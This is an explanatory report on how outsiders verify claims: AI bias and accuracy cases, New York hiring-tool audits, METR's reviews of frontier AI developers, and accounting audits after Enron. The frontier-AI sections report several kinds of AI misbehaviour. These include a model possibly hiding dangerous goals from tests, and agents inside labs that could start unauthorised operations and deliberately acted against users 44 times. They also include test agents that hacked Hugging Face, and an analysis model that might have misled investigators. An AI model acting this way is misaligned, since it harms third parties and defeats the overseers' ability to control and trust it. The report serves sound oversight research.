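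IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. As of 19 December 2023, they were not among the 100 best algorithms when ranked by how often they failed to recognise the right person. A customer could have looked this up while IntelliVision was still advertising "zero" bias. But NIST's tests couldn't have revealed how many people were in the training data. The FTC doesn't explain in its complaint how it learned the number, but unlike a customer, it can demand documents from a company it investigates.

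The FTC did not have to settle what "bias" means. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted for the complaint but added a statement, published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). He argued that unequal error rates are only one possible definition of bias, and that others might consider the developer's intentions or its efforts to avoid disparities. Since IntelliVision hadn't chosen a definition, it needed evidence for every reasonable reading of its claim, including equal error rates.

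IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order prohibits the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. IntelliVision can make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. The testers must be qualified and objective but need not be independent, so the company can still rely on its own tests. It must also keep records of those tests, including the number of people in the images and any results that contradict its claims. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and doesn't include a fine.

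The FTC approved the final order by five votes to none after receiving no public comments. Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* lists the order as in force since 13 January 2025. The FTC's case page is still labelled "Pending", although its summary describes the order as final.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, makes software that drafts clinical notes and summaries for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a *hallucination* is false or misleading output from generative AI. The Texas attorney general found the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that at least four major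 Texas hospitals used the software.

Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have a third-party auditor substantiate them. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its hallucination rate is accurate. The agreement runs for five years, but the attorney general can end it after one year on request.

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, an auditor would have to check nearly 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, according to the sampling formula for rare items. The company has produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so there are enough to sample. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's records, the work would take about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. The auditor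 would also need to define "severe" before starting, because otherwise they could later classify an embarrassing error as minor.

### What New York asks of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless the software has had a "bias audit" within the past year. The law defines this as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a tool disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

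The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out who counts as an independent auditor. The auditor must never have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, they must not work for the vendor or for an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence, and the city doesn't approve them or keep a list of them, according to the department's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

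The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. This has to state:

- the date of the audit and when the employer began using the tool
- where the data came from
- how many people the tool assessed in each sex, race and ethnicity category, and in each combination of them
- the share of each group that the tool selected, or that scored above the median
- each group's impact ratio, explained below
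- how many people the auditor left out because their sex, race or ethnicity was unknown.

Local Law 144 doesn't require the audit to reach a conclusion, and it sets no pass mark. An employer can publish terrible figures and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

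### Calculating an impact ratio

A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

American regulators traditionally use a *four-fifths rule*, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice needs investigation. It is a rule of thumb, so a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether there was unlawful discrimination.

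With only 100 people in each group, chance has a large effect. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty uses the ratio's logarithm, which has a standard error of

√(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) ≈ 0.183.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.42 to 0.86. The whole interval is below 1, so the data are strong evidence that the tool selects women less often than men, but weaker evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8. If the tool had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the interval would be about 0.54 to 0.67.

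New York doesn't require auditors to publish confidence intervals for impact ratios. In one of the city's own examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and three of them score above the median, which gives the group an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. Auditors can leave out only groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and this group makes up 2.4 per cent.

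### Changing the data changes the ratio

An auditor can calculate the ratio correctly and still get very different answers depending on whose data they use. The table starts from the same 100 women and 100 men.

| Data used | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Pooled with a larger employer that selects half of each group | 280 of 600 | 300 of 600 | 0.93 |
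| 40 applicants of unknown sex added, if all are women and the tool selected them all | 70 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| The same 40 added, if all are women and the tool selected none | 30 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 0.43 |
| Made-up applications in which women and men have identical experience | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |

New York allows the pooling in the second row. An employer can rely on an audit of several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

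Pooling can also create a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer accepts 20 per cent of both female and male applicants, and another accepts 60 per cent of both. If 80 women and 20 men apply to the first, and 20 women and 80 men apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 28 per cent for women and 52 per cent for men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.54.

The best evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics had also found no group with a ratio below 0.8 in pooled data.

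The researchers then separately examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after allowing for the number of positions tested. By this standard, 10.6 per cent of the positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. This doesn't show that the software broke the law or chose the wrong people, because the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. They recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position, and note that New York's guidance seems to encourage merging the data.

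Even in such a large dataset, race was missing for about 60 per cent of applicants and sex for 52 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, partly because some positions had too few applicants of known race to test. New York doesn't let auditors infer missing race or sex. The published summary must include the number of people left out but need not include how many of them the tool selected, so readers can't tell from the required figures whether counting those people would raise or lower the ratio.

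If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, as in the table's last row. Suppose the tool selects applicants only for long work experience, which 50 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants have. An auditor who invents pairs of applicants that differ only in sex will always get a ratio of 1.00. This would correctly show that the tool ignores sex, but not how it affects the people who actually apply. The city requires an explanation of where test data came from, but sets no standards for the data or for when there is too little real data.

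Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 44 published audit reports they could find as of early November 2024. They warn that missing demographic data could hide violations of the four-fifths rule. They also found opaque pooling and questionable test data.

### Few audits, nearly all favourable

In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the software from 13, but only 11 employers had both (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

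The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can't check whether it applies without knowing how each employer makes its decisions, so the researchers call the situation "null compliance".

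Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. This evidence is consistent with employers choosing not to publish bad results, but it doesn't prove that they do.

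Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The law's penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the people suing. California's developers face a similar choice about whether to admit that they used copyrighted books.

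The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and the department's compliance reviews inaccurate. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent went to the wrong place.

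The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, according to the business blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 likely violations. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which isn't reassuring because an applicant who never sees a notice may not know that software assessed them.

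The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both DCI and DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Federal pressure may be easing, because President Trump questioned disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule, in a 2025 executive order. Bommasani and colleagues thought the order's effect on employment law was still unclear. If employers have less to fear from federal lawsuits, they may publish more audits, but they would also have less reason to fix a tool with a low ratio.

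### What a test misses once the system is in use

Outsiders can check claims about behaviour more easily than other claims because they can create the evidence themselves, as NIST does, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Researchers can sometimes test hiring without the employers' help. In one study that Bommasani and colleagues discuss, economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7 per cent of positions. Faking applications to pymetrics would be much harder because someone has to play the games.

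The results of these tests apply only to the version and conditions tested. A customer who buys a security system gets IntelliVision's algorithm with a camera and a *match threshold*, the score at which the system accepts a face. A higher threshold lets in fewer strangers but locks out more owners, and it can change the gap in error rates between groups. A vendor could also submit a better algorithm than the one it sells, much as some car makers designed cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

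Thresholds matter in hiring audits too. For tools that score applicants, New York's impact ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose men's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation higher than women's, both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and equal numbers of men and women apply. About 46 per cent of women and 54 per cent of men score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent, it selects about 4 per cent of women and 6 per cent of men, and the ratio falls to 0.66. Some of pymetrics' clients divide applicants into finer groups than "recommend" and "do not recommend", and Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how managers used the recommendations.

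Before their study, outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. This is consistent with the later findings, because pymetrics used hundreds of models, and a model that selects groups equally in the data used to build it may not do so among applicants for a particular job.

An audit of one employer also can't show what happens to people who apply to several. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 per cent were not recommended for any of them, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. Some employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the others. These employers could all publish an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group even if their software kept rejecting the same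 people.

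## Safety claims: outside reviews of frontier developers

A developer that calls its new model safe is making claims about how the model behaves, such as that it won't help a novice build a weapon, and about the developer's own practices, such as that staff tested the model thoroughly and monitor how people use it. A few developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, have let outsiders see the internal documents needed to check the claims about practices, usually under private contracts.

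### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on an audit of a frontier developer.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access and methods | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
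| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across the company; repeats of some internal tests | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
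| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible during 2027 if someone invested heavily in the tools.

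An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on *representations*, which are formal statements by company staff that something is true. The auditor can query the model directly, but learns about its training mainly from written assurances and takes these largely at face value. For example, if a developer writes that it has no model more capable than the one under audit, the auditor would normally accept this and could therefore never hear about the company's riskiest model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some fields wouldn't count AAL-1 as an audit.

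The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An accurate audit of one product can still mislead readers about the company, which may also run unreleased research models, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An AAL-1 audit provides little information about these.

The people who developed the scale have an interest in more audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes cofounding a nonprofit to make such audits universal and discloses that five AI companies have offered it free use of their models. Three of his coauthors on the paper worked at METR, which carried out the best-documented reviews so far.

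### Anthropic's risk reports

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, mainly by testing how well they carry out long tasks on their own. Donors fund it, and AI companies give it access to their models and free credits to run them. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first review (METR, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

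METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had judged the risk of *sabotage* to be "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and the full report, including five passages it had removed from the public version. It also answered more than two dozen questions.

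METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but found significant problems with the reasoning behind 8 of the 15 claims it rated. It marked itself "uncertain" on only one claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. This claim matters because Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of such goals, and that result is not reassuring if the model behaved well because it recognised a test. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

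METR published its review after people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without evidence of a period free of major incidents, so some of the assurance came from events after the release rather than from Anthropic's arguments.

METR dropped or softened several objections after Anthropic sent explanations in private. In one case, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for bad incentives in its training tasks, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them. Staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand. Anthropic's report didn't mention the failure, so the public learned of it from METR. Anthropic also admitted to flaws in one of its experiments, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others.

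The review doesn't fit neatly into one level of Brundage and colleagues' scale. An AAL-2 auditor would see an unredacted safety argument, as METR did, and also repeat some of the company's tests. The evidence METR lists includes its own measurements of Opus 4.6 but no repeats of Anthropic's tests. METR was therefore better able to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported the company's claims than whether Anthropic had reported that evidence accurately.

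These reviews also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating AI research. The resulting *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR notes that it doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. Some risk reports don't get a full outside review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested one for the August 2026 report but had not done so.

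### Four companies with the option to leave

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined whether the AI *agents* working inside these companies (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's step-by-step reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

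METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

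The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Companies could have details removed or made anonymous, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved any of its information for publication.

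This last condition makes the list of participants hard to interpret. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking what it could publish, so a company could have read an unfavourable report and left. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. New York employers can similarly pay for a bias audit and then decide not to publish it.

METR warns that the exercise was "not designed to provide robust accountability". It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with them. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Being paid by the company under audit has weakened audits in other fields, but an unpaid reviewer can still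 fear losing access.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August.

In late July, METR had described what outside investigators would need to fully understand such an incident. The table compares the main items that The Decoder lists with the access described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

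| What METR wanted for such investigations | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. |
| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
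| Searches of the training data | None. The causes of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope. |

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to analyse the records with AI. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

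OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it allowed only 30 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, held all the evidence and could edit what the public saw. The investigators couldn't experiment on the main model, and they had to analyse the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

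The investigators describe many of the same problems. They had far too much material to read themselves, and the AI they used made errors they didn't notice for some time. They say they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. They also knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that this affected decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

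OpenAI gave the outside reviewers more evidence when they asked for it. On the first visit, which lasted two days, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit, OpenAI had supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search meant to find all the relevant agents.

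To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random entries from a separate set of records and looked for the matching actions in the transcripts. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. By the sampling formula for rare items, about 3 per cent could still be missing even if all 100 entries matched. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the comparison couldn't reveal activity that was absent from both.

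METR reached its own conclusions, but OpenAI largely determined their scope. METR didn't try to confirm OpenAI's report on the incident and hadn't seen it before publication, so OpenAI can't cite the investigation as verification of that report. The case also supports Brundage and colleagues' argument for auditing whole companies. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an audit limited to its public products would not have covered that model.

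### METR's own security

A developer that opens its models and files to a reviewer has to trust the reviewer's security. On 31 August 2026, five days after publishing the OpenAI investigation, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own.

In March, attackers stole a digital key that gave METR access to publicly available AI models. A METR researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, where a software flaw had disabled the login check. The attackers used the key for three weeks and spent credits worth about $600,000. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill drew attention to the theft, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

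In May, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished test data accessible, including some from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and believes no one accessed sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

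METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common form of security assurance. A Type I examination covers the design of security controls on a particular date, not how well they work over time. The incidents give developers a legitimate reason to keep reviewers on company premises and machines. But reviewers who work there depend on the developer for their tools and data, as the publishers did when they searched OpenAI's training data.

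### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

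Korbak says OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason for firing him. When told that the problem was how he had communicated, he replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

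The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without seeing the messages and the policies.

The researchers fear that how OpenAI has talked about the dismissals will discourage others from raising concerns. This would also affect outside reviews, because reviewers need staff to speak freely. METR relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain the Hugging Face records, and an AAL-2 audit requires interviews across the company. Employees who don't know which disclosures could get them fired will probably say less, and reviewers may not realise what these employees have left out.

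### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

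In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, two critics say that evaluators could lose their impartiality. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected commercial and political interests to influence the redactions. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worried that auditors would befriend the staff. Yet he also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless to them. It is hard to give auditors that access without some risk that they become too close to the staff.

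OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a pledge similar to Amodei's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its protocols cover matters that earlier reviews had often left to negotiation, including disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them during training and internal use. Four months is long enough for an AAL-2 audit, but the team's access is limited to agreed areas. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what the team could not examine.

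Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, and many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but praises its choice of evaluators and points out that it invited them voluntarily.

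### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires developers that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose *systemic risks*, such as helping people to make biological weapons. The developers must also test these models themselves.

A developer can go without outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why it didn't use any.

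Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, but only partly covers social harms such as addiction to AI. The code's requirement to use outside evaluators is narrower than the audits they propose, because it covers only tests of the model. The evaluators don't have to confirm that the developer followed its own safety policy, so a developer's claim about its practices could be false even if every test result was accurate.

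Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. Illinois has instead chosen to require audits.

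## Who pays and who checks the auditor: company accounts and pollution in Gujarat

American law requires listed companies to hire an outside auditor, so these auditors don't depend on an invitation as METR did at OpenAI. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat used the same arrangement for polluting factories. In an experiment, economists working with the state's regulator changed the arrangement for half the factories and measured whether the auditors became more honest.

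### What an accountant tests

An auditor breaks a set of accounts into *assertions*, the separate claims behind each figure. A company that lists $10 million of goods in its warehouse claims that the goods exist, that it owns them, that it has left none out and that the value is right. A developer that lists its training data makes much the same claims.

| Assertion | Goods in a warehouse | Training data |
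|---|---|---|
| Existence | The goods are there. | The developer trained on the datasets it lists. |
| Completeness | The list includes all the goods. | The list includes all the data. |
| Accuracy | The quantities and values are right. | The sizes and dates are right. |
| Rights | The company owns the goods. | The developer had the right to use the data. |

To test existence, an auditor picks entries from the company's books and looks for the goods. This can't reveal anything missing from the books. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from outside records and check that everything in them also appears in the books.

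A company that wants to look healthy, for example, has a reason to leave debts out of its accounts. The auditor can ask suppliers how much the company owes them, including suppliers it claims to owe nothing. Banks can list all the company's accounts and loans with them. The auditor can also look at payments made shortly after the end of the year, since some will settle debts that should have been in the accounts.

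The auditor has to contact these outsiders directly, because the company could alter or invent their replies. The Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America said that a letter confirming almost €4 billion in one of the group's accounts was a forgery.

An auditor of training data could use outside records in a similar way. Bank statements would show which data vendors the developer paid. The auditor could ask each vendor what it delivered, then look for those files in the developer's list. Cloud companies know how much data a customer stored, and websites keep logs of visits by a developer's scraping software. But vendors can only reveal purchases, and a scraper can hide its identity. If a developer downloaded pirated novels from a file-sharing network, the auditor would find no invoice and probably no supplier willing to answer questions.

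Accountants also check that the stock at the start of the year, plus purchases, minus sales, equals the stock at the end. An auditor could do a roughly equivalent check on a language model, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. If the auditor estimated 1.8 × 10²³ from the cloud company's records, the developer would have to explain the extra computing, which would be enough for another trillion tokens. The developer might have repeated some data or run experiments.

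This check could reveal a large hidden dataset but not a small one. An auditor who could estimate the computing used to within 10 per cent would have a margin of error of 200 billion tokens, while 100,000 pirated novels contain only about 13 billion.

### The four opinions

An auditor gives an *unqualified*, or clean, opinion if the accounts are fair in all *material* respects, meaning that any errors are too small to affect a reader's decisions. Otherwise, the type of opinion depends on what is wrong and how much of the accounts it affects.

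| | One part of the accounts | The accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are materially wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, generally accepts only a clean opinion on a listed company's annual accounts, so investors rarely see the other three kinds of opinion. The system depends on the auditor's willingness to refuse a clean opinion, which gives the company a strong reason to correct its accounts before the opinion is issued.

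Materiality is harder to define for training data than for company accounts, because one missing book matters a great deal to the novelist who wrote it, whereas one missing invoice hardly matters to an investor in a large company. An auditor who treated anything below 1 per cent of the data as immaterial could give a clean opinion on a list that left out all 100,000 pirated novels.

### Enron and the law that followed

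The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships it treated as separate businesses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given the accounts clean opinions. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost more than the audit fee by giving an honest but unwelcome opinion.

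Enron's accounts were incomplete. The chief executive of Andersen, its auditor, told Congress that Enron had withheld information about one partnership and that Andersen had made an error of judgement about another. Better access might have prevented the first failure but not the second. Buying synthetic data from a separate company could similarly hide a developer's use of pirated books.

Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

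Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years. It gave independent directors, rather than managers, the job of hiring the auditor, though companies still paid their own auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision that registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms.

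### How often auditors fall short

PCAOB inspectors examine the files for a selection of each firm's audits. They visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Part I.A of the published report contains the most serious findings, which are audits where, according to the inspectors, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such deficiencies at the six largest firms. The first four in the table are the Big Four.

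| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rates are higher in other parts of the profession. The PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms at 39 per cent in 2024, down from 46 per cent the year before. Inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

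Inspectors choose most audits for review because they look risky, so the failure rate across all of a firm's audits could be much lower than these figures. An auditor can also approve correct accounts on too little evidence, so the figures don't mean that a third of BDO's clients published false accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. But an opinion based on too little evidence is still a serious failure, because readers can't tell it from a well-supported one.

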